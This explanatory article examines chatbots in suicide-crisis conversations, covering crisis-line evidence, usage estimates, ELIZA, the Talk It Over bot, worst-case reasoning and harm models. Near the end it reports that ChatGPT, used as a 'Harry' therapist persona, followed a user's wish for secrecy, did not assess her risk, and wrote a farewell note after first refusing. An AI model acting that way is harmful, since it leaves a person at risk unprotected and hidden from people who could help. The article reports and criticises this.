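# Chatbots that try to talk people out of suicide: how they fail, and how developers can test and limit the risk

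## What a crisis conversation is meant to achieve, and how many now happen with chatbots

In a crisis conversation, a person discloses suicidal thoughts, self-harm or an intention to die, either openly or through hints. Until recently, they would have been talking to a relative, a friend, a clinician or a trained responder on a crisis line, reached by phone, text or online chat. Anyone in the United States can call or text 988 at any hour, and Samaritans answers on 116 123 in the United Kingdom. Now people in crisis are often talking to a chatbot. Some developers build chatbots specifically to support people in suicidal crisis and talk them out of acting, but many more people in crisis turn to a chatbot they already use for other things.

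### From passing thoughts to imminent risk

Suicidal ideation, or thinking about ending one's life, ranges from a passing wish to be dead, through active thoughts of suicide, to a specific plan. The range then continues beyond ideation to intent, preparation and an attempt. *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), stresses that people move along this range in both directions, sometimes within a single conversation. Self-harm without any wish to die is a distinct behaviour, though people who self-harm are at higher risk of suicide later.

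Suicidal thoughts are far more common than suicide. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026) cites a US survey in which 5.2% of adults, about 13.2 million people, reported serious thoughts of suicide. The US suicide rate in 2022 was 14.2 per 100,000 people. Because this gap is so large, nobody can reliably predict who will attempt suicide, and the paper notes that predictions from risk factors alone are only slightly better than chance. A responder therefore cannot wait to be certain of the risk before helping.

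The acute phase of a suicidal crisis is often short. For *The Duration of the Suicidal Process* (2009), Deisenhammer and colleagues interviewed 82 patients after a suicide attempt. Almost half said that ten minutes or less had passed between their first thought of suicide in that episode and the attempt. Keeping a person company through that phase may save their life.

The classic evidence for this idea is a 1970s follow-up study of 515 people who were physically stopped from attempting suicide at one public site in the United States between 1937 and 1971. About 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes, in many cases decades later, which is hard to reconcile with the belief that people who are stopped will just go elsewhere. But the study could include only people whom somebody had managed to stop, and those who act too quickly or privately for that may differ from them. Death records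 can also miss people who have moved away. The remaining 6% or so is still high compared with the general population. *Completed Suicide After a Suicide Attempt*, which followed patients for 37 years, found that suicides were still occurring almost four decades after the original attempt. A good crisis conversation therefore has to address both the immediate crisis, which may pass in minutes, and a vulnerability that may last for life.

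### What a trained responder does

Training programmes use different terms but teach much the same sequence. The responder first asks about suicide directly, in plain words. Many crisis lines use a framework called QPR (Question, Persuade, Refer), which is also taught to the public so that they can ask about suicide, encourage the person to accept help and direct them to it.

Asking about suicide does not appear to plant the idea, though newcomers often fear it will. In *Evaluating Iatrogenic Risk of Youth Suicide Screening Programs*, Gould and colleagues (2005) randomly assigned 2,342 students in six New York high schools to a survey with or without questions about suicide, then measured their distress straight afterwards and again two days later. The students who got the questions were no more distressed or suicidal than the others. Among students with symptoms of depression or a past suicide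 attempt, who would be most at risk if the fear were right, those who got the questions were if anything slightly less distressed. Dazzi and colleagues (2014) reviewed 13 studies of adolescents and adults and found no significant increase in suicidal thoughts in any of them.

Asking people whether they are thinking of suicide does not guarantee a true answer. In *Chatbots and Suicide* (Speaking of Suicide, 2025), Stacey Freedenthal, a clinical social worker who specialises in suicide, describes a study of suicide deaths in which half of the people had denied suicidal thoughts in their final week.

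If the answer is yes, the responder asks whether the person has a plan, whether they intend to act on it and when, and whether they have attempted suicide before. Past attempts and past self-harm are the strongest predictors of later suicide. Clinicians often structure these questions with the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, so that different services describe severity in the same terms. The responder also asks about protective factors, such as reasons for living, people the person feels close to, and any treatment already under way. These can exist alongside serious risks. As Saltz and Leibowicz explain, someone with severe depression and a recent loss may still have strong protection from family ties, and a responder can strengthen that protection during the conversation.

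The responder tries to lower distress from the first sentence to the end of the conversation by listening, acknowledging the pain and slowing the pace, perhaps with a breathing exercise. The hard part is accepting the person's feeling without endorsing their conclusion. When someone says they are a burden, the responder should acknowledge that the feeling is real and painful, then help them examine whether the belief is true. Agreeing that they are a burden would be a failure, even if the responder said it warmly.

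Once the person is calmer, the two of them write a short safety plan that lists the person's own warning signs, things they can do alone to cope, people and places that help, and whom to contact in an emergency. The person supplies the content, because they are unlikely to use a coping strategy from a stranger's list. A crisis line number alone is not a safety plan. Stanley, Brown and colleagues (2018) studied 1,640 patients at US veterans' hospitals, comparing emergency departments that offered safety planning and follow-up telephone calls with departments that gave usual care. Over six months, about 3% of patients in the departments offering planning and calls showed suicidal behaviour, compared with about 5% in the usual-care departments. The researchers did not randomise the hospitals, and the calls may explain part of the difference.

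A safety plan also covers the person's surroundings. The responder helps them move anything they might use to harm themselves out of easy reach, often by asking a relative or friend to keep it for a while. An hour's delay matters a great deal if the worst of the urge lasts minutes.

The last step is to connect the person to continuing help. A referral tells them about a service, for example by giving them its number, while a human handoff puts them in touch with a human responder before the conversation ends. In what clinicians call a "warm" handoff, one provider brings the person directly to the next. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research in adolescents with depression and anxiety in which this worked significantly better than an electronic referral. Many people drop out at this point. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Postcrisis Suicide Prevention* studied high-risk patients who refuse treatment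 after leaving hospital or soon abandon it. The researchers sent half of them short, undemanding letters over five years, and that half had a significantly lower suicide rate for the first two years.

A responder who believes that someone is about to attempt suicide, or has already done so, may call emergency services without that person's agreement. This can save the person's life, but it can also lead to a police visit or an involuntary hospital stay, and some people avoid crisis lines because they fear those outcomes.

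### How well crisis lines do it

A chatbot's results mean little without a comparison, and the obvious one is a human crisis line. In *An Evaluation of Crisis Hotline Outcomes* (2007), Gould, Kalafat and colleagues had responders assess 1,085 suicidal callers at the start and end of the call. Intent to die, hopelessness and psychological pain all fell. Interviewers later reached 380 of the callers, and about 12% of them said the call had kept them from killing or harming themselves. However, the study had no comparison group. People tend to call when they feel worst, and some would have felt better an hour later anyway.

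A later experiment avoids part of that problem. Gould, Cross and colleagues (2013) randomised the order in which centres on the US national line received a two-day course in suicide intervention, then had observers rate 1,507 calls. Callers who reached a trained counsellor were less suicidal, less depressed and more hopeful by the end of the call than those who reached a counsellor without the training. Both groups had called at a bad moment, so natural recovery cannot explain the difference, which shows that what the responder does in the conversation matters.

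Responders do not always handle crisis calls well. Mishara and colleagues (2007) had observers silently listen to and rate 2,611 live calls to 14 US centres. In about half of the 1,431 crisis calls, the responder never asked about suicidal thoughts, which is the first step of the procedure. About 16% of calls fell below the researchers' minimum standard, and centres varied widely.

These studies predate 988, the three-digit number that replaced the US national line's old number in July 2022. It is harder to establish whether 988 has reduced suicides than whether callers feel better. The whole country got the number on the same day, so researchers can't compare regions with and without it, and national suicide rates change for many reasons. They have to rely on weaker comparisons, such as between states that took up the service quickly and those that did so slowly.

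No service prevents every death. Freedenthal, in Speaking of Suicide, cites a finding that roughly 10% of Americans who died by suicide had seen a mental health professional within the previous week. A fair test of a chatbot compares it with how trained people actually perform, including on their bad calls.

### The kinds of chatbot

A rule-based chatbot, such as ELIZA in the 1960s, picks its replies by matching patterns in the text, with no learned language model. A language model composes each reply afresh, so it can respond to almost anything, but nobody can read all its possible replies in advance, as designers can with a rule-based program.

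The other three terms classify products by purpose. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language-model products meant for any task. Companion chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI offer friendship, romance or role-play with a persistent character. Purpose-built systems such as Wysa and Woebot are explicitly offered for mental-health support.

Purpose-built mental health chatbots can be rule-based, and until recently most were. *Current Landscape of Mental Health Conversational Agents From a Trauma-Informed Care Lens*, a review of published studies, covered 28 such systems. Sixteen ran on rules, nine mixed rules with generative AI, and only one was fully generative. The studies described a crisis feature for only half of the systems, although some of the others may have had one that went unreported. A mental-health label does not guarantee that a chatbot can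 handle a crisis. Elbarbary and colleagues report that none of the 29 commercial chatbots in one evaluation responded adequately to a suicidal crisis, but that a few systems clinicians had helped design showed more promise.

### How many people bring suicidal thoughts to a chatbot

Most discussions start from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have a conversation with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that about 0.05% of all messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, as the technology newsletter Platformer pointed out, so the first percentage amounts to about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February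 2026) put weekly users above 900 million but gave no new percentage. At the 2025 rate, that would be about 1.35 million people a week.

These numbers are rough, and OpenAI warns that they may change materially as its methods improve. Accurate counting is difficult because the group is so small. If 150 of every 100,000 users belong to it, a detector that wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others adds about 100 false alarms. A count of explicit indicators also leaves out people who only hint.

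Estimates depend even more on the definition than on the detector. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, ran a classifier over 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from a public collection. They counted 0.21% of conversations when they required a real person explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem, and 4.9%, 23 times as many, when they accepted any conversation that touched on mental health. In a check against human ratings, the classifier wrongly flagged about 5% of unrelated conversations. If it erred at that rate across the whole collection, false alarms could make up much of the 4.9%.

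Surveys usually measure whether people have ever used a chatbot for emotional support, and they produce far higher numbers. For *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. Of these, 19.2% had asked a chatbot for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, and 63.3% of those who had done so had told nobody about it. The same team's previous survey, with slightly different wording, had found 13.1%. The team dates that survey to 2024, but *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* gives its fieldwork as February and March 2025, so the rise took about nine months. More than nine in ten of the young users called the advice at least somewhat helpful, but they were mostly rating help with ordinary bad days, so the figure is weak evidence of how well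 chatbots help in suicidal crises.

In an October 2025 survey of 1,805 Americans aged 18 to 49, 35.2% used AI tools for mental health support at least weekly, according to *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*. The survey classed 5.5% as "heavy users", who regularly spend hours discussing their mental health with AI. Respondents came from a commercial online panel, whose members probably use such tools more than most people. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* reports a range of 24% to 47% across adult surveys. *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider* cites about 37% of adults in the United Kingdom and 28% of a community sample in Australia.

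None of these surveys measures how many people would turn to a chatbot about suicidal thoughts in particular. *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts* (Heo, McBride and colleagues, 2026) described that rate as still unknown in August 2026. The study included 58 people with significant depression or anxiety, too few for a national estimate.

More is known about why people turn to chatbots. Samaritans points to instant access, privacy, freedom from judgement and waiting lists for other help. In 2025 more than half a million people in the UK were referred for talking therapy on the National Health Service but never reached the top of the waiting list. Yet waiting lists may not be the main reason. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of Reddit posts followed by a survey of 202 people with recent mental health problems, found that respondents most often turned to AI because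 they feared burdening the people they loved, being judged, or setting off consequences they could not control. Respondents who had thought about suicide in the past year also reported relying more on the chatbot, having more destabilising experiences and receiving more replies that could facilitate harm.

That pattern does not prove that chatbots made anyone worse, since people in deeper trouble may use them differently. But it does mean that a crisis chatbot is likely to have users who have told nobody else. Some of them might otherwise have talked to a friend or a crisis line, and others might not have talked to anyone. An ineffective chatbot may harm these users even though they can close the window at any time.

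## Simple chatbots before language models, from ELIZA to a listening bot

People confided in chatbots long before any chatbot could make sense of what they typed. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote ELIZA, often considered the first chatbot, in the mid-1960s. More than fifty years later, a few Samaritans volunteers offered a program not much more complicated than ELIZA to over 10,000 people, most of whom had searched the web because they felt low. Both programs are simple enough that a reader can follow how they produce a reply and see how much of the conversation comes from the person.

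### How ELIZA produced a reply

ELIZA itself knew no topic. It read a separate file, the script, which held a list of keywords and the rules that went with them. The famous script, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, one who mostly reflects the client's words back and encourages them to go on. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, described the method in full. One of his own examples, "You are very helpful", goes through it like this:

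1. The program scans the sentence from left to right and looks up each word in the keyword list. Only "you" is there.
2. During the same scan it swaps "you" and "I", so that the reply will point the right way. The sentence is now "I are very helpful".
3. Had it found several keywords, it would take the one with the highest rank, a number set by the script's author. Here it has only one.
4. It tries the decomposition rules for that keyword, which are templates for cutting a sentence into parts. The first template needs the words "I remind you of", so it fails. The next needs only "I are", so it fits, and "very helpful" is left over as the last part.
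5. A reassembly rule attaches that last part to a stock phrase, and ELIZA prints "What makes you think I am very helpful".

Each time a sentence fits the same template, the program uses the next reassembly rule on the list, so it doesn't repeat a rule until it has used them all.

Ranking matters in longer sentences. "I know everybody laughed at me" contains both "I" and "everybody". If the program took the first keyword, it might answer "You say you know everybody laughed at you". Weizenbaum ranked "everybody" higher because people who say "everybody" or "always" usually have a particular person or event in mind, so the program asks who in particular they are thinking of. A good therapist might ask the same question, but the program had only the word's numerical rank, not Weizenbaum's reason for it.

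If no template for a keyword fits, ELIZA tries the next-highest keyword, according to *Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers* (2024). If the message has no keyword, the program falls back on a remark such as "Please go on" or "I see". Whenever "my" is the top keyword, ELIZA also stores a reworded copy of the sentence. Later, when it finds nothing else to respond to, it can print "Earlier you said your..." followed by the stored words, which looks to the user as if it has been thinking about what they said.

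Historians can check this account against the program, because researchers found the original code in Weizenbaum's archives. For *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025), they ran the code with the 1966 script, and its output matched the published sample conversation except in two places.

Several of these rules would do harm in a crisis conversation. Once ELIZA finds a keyword, it discards everything after the next comma or full stop. If someone writes a sentence about their day that contains a keyword, and then says in the same message that they want to die, the program replies only about their day.

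Echoing people's words is risky too. Weizenbaum explained his templates with a rule that turns any sentence beginning "I am" into a question beginning "How long have you been", whatever the remaining words mean. The rule turns "I am a burden" into "How long have you been a burden?" This implies that the person is a burden, a belief that a trained responder would help them examine. A script's author can read every template beforehand, but not every reply, because the user supplies some of the words.

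### The illusion of understanding

Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that Weizenbaum wanted to build a platform for studying how people interpret, and misinterpret, what a machine tells them, rather than a therapist. He chose the psychiatric interview because a psychiatrist can appear ignorant of everyday things without seeming stupid. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the psychiatrist has a purpose in asking, not that he has never heard of boats. People talking to ELIZA make sense of its replies in the same way, by assuming there is a purpose behind them.

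As early as 1966, Weizenbaum saw a danger in how easily ELIZA could create the illusion that it understood people, and therefore that its judgement deserved to be believed. He wrote that one of the program's main objectives so far had been to conceal its lack of understanding, and that a useful system would have to reveal it. His test of understanding was whether a listener can draw valid conclusions from what it hears, which keeping a conversation going does little to show.

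In crisis work, a responder who didn't catch whether the caller has a suicide plan needs to ask again, but a program that says "I see" when it doesn't understand gives the caller no sign that it has missed anything.

The sample conversation in the 1966 paper, in which a woman says her boyfriend made her come in because she is depressed, is poor evidence of how real users behaved. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) explained that he told new users to imagine a problem they might take to a psychiatrist and to stay in that role throughout. The replies quickly got worse when users stepped out of it. The text of the sample also changed between drafts. In *Weizenbaum's Secretary*, Berry and Ciston (2024) compared the versions and found that the woman hoped to get along with her father in the March 1965 draft, but with her mother in the published version. They think Weizenbaum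 probably drew on several conversations.

### The secretary who asked for privacy

Writers often tell a story about ELIZA to show how easily a machine can fool people. Weizenbaum first printed it in 1967. His secretary had watched him work on the program for a long time, and one day she asked to talk to it. "Of course, she knew she was talking to a machine", he wrote. After typing a few sentences, she asked him to leave the room.

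The story changed as people retold it, starting with Weizenbaum himself. His 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, still says she must have known it was only a program, but leaves out that she had asked to try it. In a later recording, broadcast by the podcast 99% Invisible, he remembers inviting her to his office and sitting her down at the keyboard. Other people added details. A passage by the chatbot developer Richard Wallace, quoted on a Seton Hill University page, says she was furious to learn that Weizenbaum could read the logs, and treats her as a naive user whom the program deceived. Invention & Technology's *Joe and Eliza* attributes the lines of the published sample conversation to her.

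Berry and Ciston warn that later writers have probably merged two people, the secretary and the "young lady" in the sample conversation. A former colleague of Weizenbaum's told them that the two were the same woman, but they had found no record to settle the question. In August 2024 they added that they were highly certain of the secretary's name and were still discussing how to acknowledge her.

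So nothing in the record suggests that she took ELIZA for a person. Techdirt's *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots* makes this point against a recent television version of the story. She was typing something personal while her employer stood there, and she wanted him to leave. People also want privacy when they write in a diary, without believing that the diary understands them.

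Researchers now use the term "ELIZA effect" for the habit of reading far more understanding into a computer's words than is there. Weizenbaum saw the secretary's request as an example, and by 1976 he was writing that short exposure to ELIZA could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The anecdote is too weak to support that claim, but it does show that a person may confide in a program while knowing what it is, which matters more for crisis chatbots. A notice saying "you are talking to a bot" corrects a false belief, but it won't necessarily stop anyone from disclosing suicidal thoughts. It may even make disclosure easier for people who are afraid of being judged or of burdening someone, as many of the chatbot users in the previous section were.

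### Colby's proposal and Weizenbaum's objection

Some psychiatrists saw such programs as a possible treatment. In *A computer method of psychotherapy*, Colby, Watt and Gilbert (1966) described their own program, which, like ELIZA, let people type whatever they liked. Kenneth Colby was a Stanford psychiatrist who had advised Weizenbaum on earlier software. Unlike Weizenbaum, he wanted his program to help patients.

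The three men argued for the program because therapists were scarce. In a passage reproduced by eMHIC, a digital mental health network, they estimated that one computer system could handle several hundred patients an hour. They expected the human therapist to help design and run the system, not to be replaced by it. In lines quoted in the Open University's *A Very Brief History of AI*, they wrote that the program needed more work before clinical use, and that hospitals short of therapists could have it if the method proved beneficial.

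*Not So Automated Psychotherapy*, a 2026 conference paper on the period, reports that, like Colby, many American psychiatrists and psychologists of the 1960s dreamed of automating parts of their work. According to Berry and Ciston, Weizenbaum later recalled that psychiatrists around Cambridge, Massachusetts, bombarded him with requests to develop ELIZA for patients, and he called the psychiatrists "instant converts". The group he worked with at Massachusetts General Hospital was warier and used ELIZA as a research instrument, because it held one side of a conversation steady while they studied the other. In one of their published exchanges, a subject tells the program about having been very depressed, and the program asks to hear more about these feelings, then asks the subject to elaborate.

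Weizenbaum answered Colby in his 1976 book. He did not deny that AI was possible, as the University of St Andrews lecture notes *Computer Power and Human Reason* point out, but he objected to some uses of it, including therapy. According to a Danish text at Datamuseum.dk, the book's preface records his shock that Colby could take such an idea seriously.

Colby had a reply to the charge that machines would dehumanise patients. He had argued in 1967 that herding thousands of people into mental hospitals already dehumanised them, and that computers might let staff treat them as individuals again.

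Colby's case depends on whether the program helps patients, which a trial could confirm or refute. Weizenbaum thought it wrong to hand this kind of encounter to a machine even if patients felt better afterwards, so evidence of benefit would not answer his objection. He never tried ELIZA in a clinic and did not think it would be ethical to. His argument is little help to someone who shares his view of therapy but has to decide what to offer a person in distress at night when every human line is busy.

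A computer can also help without understanding anything, because a program with a fixed list of questions asks all of them every time, in the same words. The psychiatrist John Greist began developing computer programs for patients after noticing that he forgot to ask them important questions and that his wording changed their answers, according to Psychiatric Times' *Physician Fills Niche With Self-Administered Psychotherapy Programs*. Consistent questioning is useful because human responders often fail to ask about suicidal thoughts, as Mishara and colleagues found. But ELIZA had no fixed list of questions. It followed whatever the person typed, so it would never raise the subject of suicide itself. For a listening program to ask questions reliably, its developer has to add an interview script.

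Predictability also lasts only as long as nobody changes the program, a condition that later failed with Tessa, an eating-disorder chatbot.

### Talk It Over

The case for the Talk It Over bot was a more modest version of Colby's argument from scarcity. Its founder and first two recruits were current or former Samaritans volunteers in the United Kingdom, and they knew that far more people wanted to talk to Samaritans than the volunteers could answer. Their first program therefore only had to be better than ringing Samaritans and getting the engaged tone, rather than match a human listener.

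The 2018 prototype, called the Feelings Feline, posed as a cat, partly so that users would forgive its simple replies, but users did not like the cat. Its replies were all generic, little more than "I hear you" or "I'm listening". Later versions looked for certain strings of text and gave a more tailored answer when they found one, and otherwise used the generic replies. This method closely resembles ELIZA's. The team used no machine learning and was nervous about adding any, because nobody could fully explain what such a system would do.

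Most users came through Google ads shown to people who searched for phrases like "I'm feeling depressed". The bot asked them to rate how they felt from 1 (terrible) to 10 (great). It explained that it was not human, and they had to click a line agreeing to talk to it "even though you are a simple bot". They could either let the team read the conversation without knowing who they were, or have nobody ever see it. Then they typed freely for as long as they wanted and rated their mood again at the end.

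The bot followed the Samaritans approach, so it gave no advice and did not tell people to cheer up. Users could talk about suicidal thoughts, and the bot might explain that it was too simple to call an ambulance for them. This was honest about its limits, but the bot mainly listened and did none of the planning or handoff to a human that a trained responder would work towards.

By 2020 more than 10,000 people had used it. The average change in mood, closing score minus opening score, ranged from about 0.3 points for the earliest prototype to 0.99 for the best-performing version of the interface. These effects are small to medium relative to the spread of the scores, and would very rarely occur by chance if the true average change were zero. The team could not show that any version was better than the one before it, so the improvement from 0.3 to 0.99 may be partly due to chance.

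Some users were delighted. They told the bot things they felt unable to tell any human, and several said they were surprised that it helped. Others said only a person could give them what they needed, or that talking to a bot reminded them how lonely they were.

### What the scores can bear

Only about 3,300 people gave a closing score, which leaves some 6,700 whose mood at the end nobody knows. It is easy to work out how badly they would have to have fared to wipe out the gain. Take the most favourable figure and apply it to everyone who answered:

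3,300 × 0.99 ≈ 3,270 points gained

3,270 ÷ 6,700 ≈ 0.49 points

If the people who left without a score felt worse by an average of about half a point (0.49), the average change across all users would be zero. With the prototype's average gain of 0.3, a fall of 0.15 would be enough. The actual break-even point is lower than 0.49, because the 0.99 gain came from the best version, which only some of the 3,300 users had.

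People who find the replies useless, or who become more upset while typing, have an obvious reason to leave early. Some of the missing users may instead have closed the window because they felt better and had other things to do, and there is no evidence that the missing users felt worse. Half a point on a ten-point scale is also a small difference.

There was also no control group, so natural recovery may explain some of the gain, as it may for callers to crisis lines. The wording of the final question, on the other hand, may have made the gain look smaller. It reminded users of their opening score, which probably encouraged some of them to give the same number again, and a large group did report no change. These two biases could partly cancel out, but nobody can tell by how much without a control group.

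Even a reliable average would hide the users who matter most here. Changes in mood varied widely, and a few people ended up feeling much worse than when they started, although more ended up feeling much better. That may be a good result overall for a service meant to cheer people up, but in a crisis service, the few who got much worse could be the ones in danger.

The engaged-tone argument also has a gap. Most of the bot's users had come from a Google search, where the results included advice from the National Health Service and similar bodies, rather than from a failed call to Samaritans. The founder was open about this, and said the assumption most likely to overturn the project's estimates of its own value was the one about what users would otherwise have done. Callers who hear an engaged tone also know that nobody has answered and can try again or ring someone else, whereas a person who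 has spent an hour reading "I hear you" from a chatbot may feel that they have already asked for help.

A clinician who tried the bot raised a different objection. Its whole method was to let people express what was on their minds, which could make things worse for those who tend to worry or go over the same painful thoughts again and again. The clinician thought the bot would be great for most people, but would not have recommended it to patients with generalised anxiety disorder or dependent personality traits, and warned against assuming that a therapeutic approach can never do harm.

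The founder replied mainly that therapists have hardly any data on individual sentences when they argue over what to say to a client, and that a program that gives identical replies to thousands of people could test one sentence against another. The Massachusetts General group had wanted ELIZA for a similar reason. To address the clinician's point that different conditions need different treatment, the founder suggested that the bot could give users standard questionnaires for depression and anxiety and adapt to the results.

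That would be a sensible way to find the people at risk, but it doesn't address the worry about rumination, because the bot would still need something better to do for them than listen. The usual depression questionnaire, the PHQ-9, also includes a question about thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm, so a bot that used it would need a proper response when someone answered yes.

Nobody knew how long the improvement in mood lasted. The founder's guesses ran from a few hours to a week, and one commenter expected minutes or hours. An improvement that brief does little for depression, but it might help a lot in a suicidal crisis, because the most dangerous phase is often short. The bot would have to reach people during that phase and weaken their intention to act. Its scores can't establish whether it did either, because they record general mood, and a person can feel a point better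 after typing everything out and still have the same plan. The project claimed no effect on suicide. The crisis-line studies by Gould and colleagues came closer to testing for such an effect, because they measured how suicidal callers were.

The precedent is stronger evidence about disclosure. In 2018 the founder built a small website to explain the prototype, unaware that the website service had automatically added a chat box. Visitors, many of them in great distress, started typing into the box, and their messages arrived in the founder's inbox. The founder felt obliged to answer them all personally. Nobody had designed the box to encourage people to confide in it, or told visitors that anyone was listening. Developers who offer an open text field to people who feel low should expect some of them to use it in a crisis, but this use is not evidence that the reply will help.

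## List the ways the system can leave someone worse off

Averages like Talk It Over's can hide harm to individual users, so a reviewer also needs to check what happens to the person the chatbot serves worst, who may be one user in a thousand.

### Reasons for assuming the worst case

People who work on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, often reason about the worst case. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris lists six reasons for doing this and points out that people often mix them up. Some of these reasons apply much better to a crisis chatbot than others.

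"Murphyjitsu", as he calls one of them, fits best. Sometimes things turn out well only if a long list of unlikely mishaps all fail to happen, so it is worth preventing each of them even though none is likely. Suppose a chatbot can fail people in eight separate ways, and each occurs independently in 1% of crisis conversations. The share of conversations with at least one failure is then

1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 0.077

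or about one in thirteen. A developer who dismissed every failure as rare would miss this.

People are also too optimistic about their own plans, and those who build a tool for people in crisis naturally picture it helping.

Cryptographers assume that somebody is reading every message, though usually nobody is, because a method that survives this assumption also works in easier conditions. A chatbot developer can likewise assume that the user has told nobody else, only hints at the danger and will not ring a crisis line. But encryption does no harm to people whom nobody is spying on, whereas sending the police to someone with a passing thought of suicide can do a lot of harm. The developer therefore has to plan for two worst cases, one in which the system overlooks a person in danger and one in which it treats a person in little danger as an emergency.

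A person in crisis is rarely trying to defeat a chatbot, though some people do steer it away from advice they don't want. So the usual reason for assuming the worst in alignment, that an opponent is searching for weaknesses, mostly does not apply here. Against such an opponent a single gap can be fatal, so designers have to aim for something close to infallible. Without an opponent, Shlegeris argues, what matters is how common failures are, which a developer can measure and set a limit on. Nor should anyone assume that most of a chatbot's possible replies are harmful, which would be another reason for pessimism. His remaining reason for assuming the worst, to put effort where it changes the outcome most, favours work on the users at serious risk.

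A developer can list these failures without believing that the chatbot harms most of its users. Shlegeris repeats Mary Phuong's distinction between expecting things to go badly and choosing to work on the cases where they do, and listing failures requires only the second.

### When "at worst it does nothing" is false

People often defend a weak chatbot by saying that at worst it does nothing. A simple model shows when they are right:

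net effect = b − d × h − x

Here b is the chatbot's average benefit per user, d is the share of users for whom it displaces other help, h is the benefit that this help would have given them, and x is the average direct harm per user, for instance from a reply that agrees that someone is a burden. Displacement means that talking to the chatbot takes the place of help the person would otherwise have sought or received.

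Take a chatbot that neither helps nor directly harms anyone, so that b and x are both zero. For h, the study of US veterans by Stanley, Brown and colleagues gives a rough figure. If safety planning and follow-up calls explain the whole difference it found, from about 5% of patients showing suicidal behaviour to 3%, they spared about 2 people in 100, so h = 0.02. Suppose that 10% of the chatbot's users would otherwise have received help as good as that:

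0 − 0.10 × 0.02 − 0 = −0.002

Among 10,000 users, 1,000 miss the help, and 20 more people show suicidal behaviour than would have without the chatbot. A reviewer could read every transcript and find no harmful reply. Any chatbot with no benefit of its own does harm if it keeps users from help that would have lowered their risk, even if its replies cause no harm directly.

If the same chatbot is used when every crisis line is busy, and the person has no therapist and would not have confided in anyone they know, it has no other help to displace. This makes d × h zero, so the net effect is zero too. The defence holds in this case, provided the replies do no direct harm. The Talk It Over founder had this situation in mind when comparing the bot with an engaged tone.

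The 10% is invented, because nobody has a good estimate of d. Much of the help people get is also less thorough than what the veterans received. Delay matters too, because help that comes after the most dangerous phase may be much less useful. But if a chatbot persuades more people to seek help than it draws away, d is negative and the middle term becomes a gain.

In this model, a chatbot can also help people on average while leaving one group worse off. Suppose it lowers every user's risk of suicidal behaviour by b = 0.002 and does no direct harm. Of its 10,000 users, 9,500 have no other help, and 19 fewer of them show suicidal behaviour. The other 500 have a therapist or a close friend, and half of them stop confiding in that person, which raises their risk by 0.02. The net effect for this group is 0.002 − 0.5 × 0.02 = −0.008, so 4 more of them show suicidal behaviour. Overall, 15 fewer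 people do, and an evaluation that reported only the average would correctly show a benefit. The 500 may be the easiest to protect, because they already have someone who could help. The chatbot could ask early on who else knows about their suicidal thoughts.

### Sophie Rottenberg and "Harry"

Sophie Rottenberg's parents, best friend and therapist did not know how much danger she was in before she died by suicide in early February 2025, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). Rottenberg, 29, had left her job as a public health policy analyst in Washington in 2024. That autumn she was anxious and sleeping badly, and she moved in with her parents in Ithaca, New York. Her father, a psychologist at Cornell University who studies depression and has had it himself, helped her find a local therapist.

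Months later the friend asked to see Rottenberg's laptop and found a nearly 1,800-page log of her conversations with ChatGPT. Most of it was about everyday things such as recipes, cover letters and names for a puppy. But she had also used a prompt from Reddit to make ChatGPT act as a therapist called Harry, and had told it that she was having suicidal thoughts.

Many of the replies sounded right. ChatGPT praised her courage in telling it and gave her a six-step plan that included seeing a professional, making a safety plan and contacting 988. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, acknowledged this in an essay excerpted in Up@dawn 2.0's *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life* (2025), writing that the chatbot had also suggested a list of emergency contacts and advised her daughter to limit access to things she might use to harm herself. Someone checking each reply separately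 against a list of required items would have passed several of them.

The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who runs a nonprofit for people with suicidal thoughts, read the log for NPR. She found that ChatGPT was responding to Rottenberg's requests and not necessarily to her state of mind. Whiteside would have first asked about the suicidal thoughts, including what they had been like that day, when the first one came and what had happened just before it. She would also have explored why Rottenberg did not want to tell her therapist, and told her how many people in the same position had found someone they could trust. Reiley noticed that Harry did not assess the risk or question her daughter's harsh view of herself. She thinks the advice was easy to ignore because so much of it came as bullet points. Some safeguards also failed, and ChatGPT wrote a farewell note after first refusing to.

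The chatbot made it easier for Rottenberg to keep her distress secret, as she wanted. WKBW, a television station in Buffalo, reports that she instructed the persona to keep everything private and discouraged it from making referrals. ChatGPT still referred her to other help, but a trained responder would have treated the request for secrecy as a warning sign and asked what she feared would happen if someone knew. In her essay, Reiley wrote that Harry did not kill her daughter, but that AI "catered to Sophie's impulse to hide the worst". She told NPR that without the chatbot, more of her daughter's distress would probably have spilled over into relationships with real people, and her daughter might still be alive.

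Nobody can know whether Reiley is right about that. Her daughter was deeply ashamed of being unwell, and people hid suicidal thoughts from their therapists long before chatbots existed. The log better supports a narrower claim, that for months a chatbot received warnings no human had and gave sensible general advice, but no one able to help found out about the danger.

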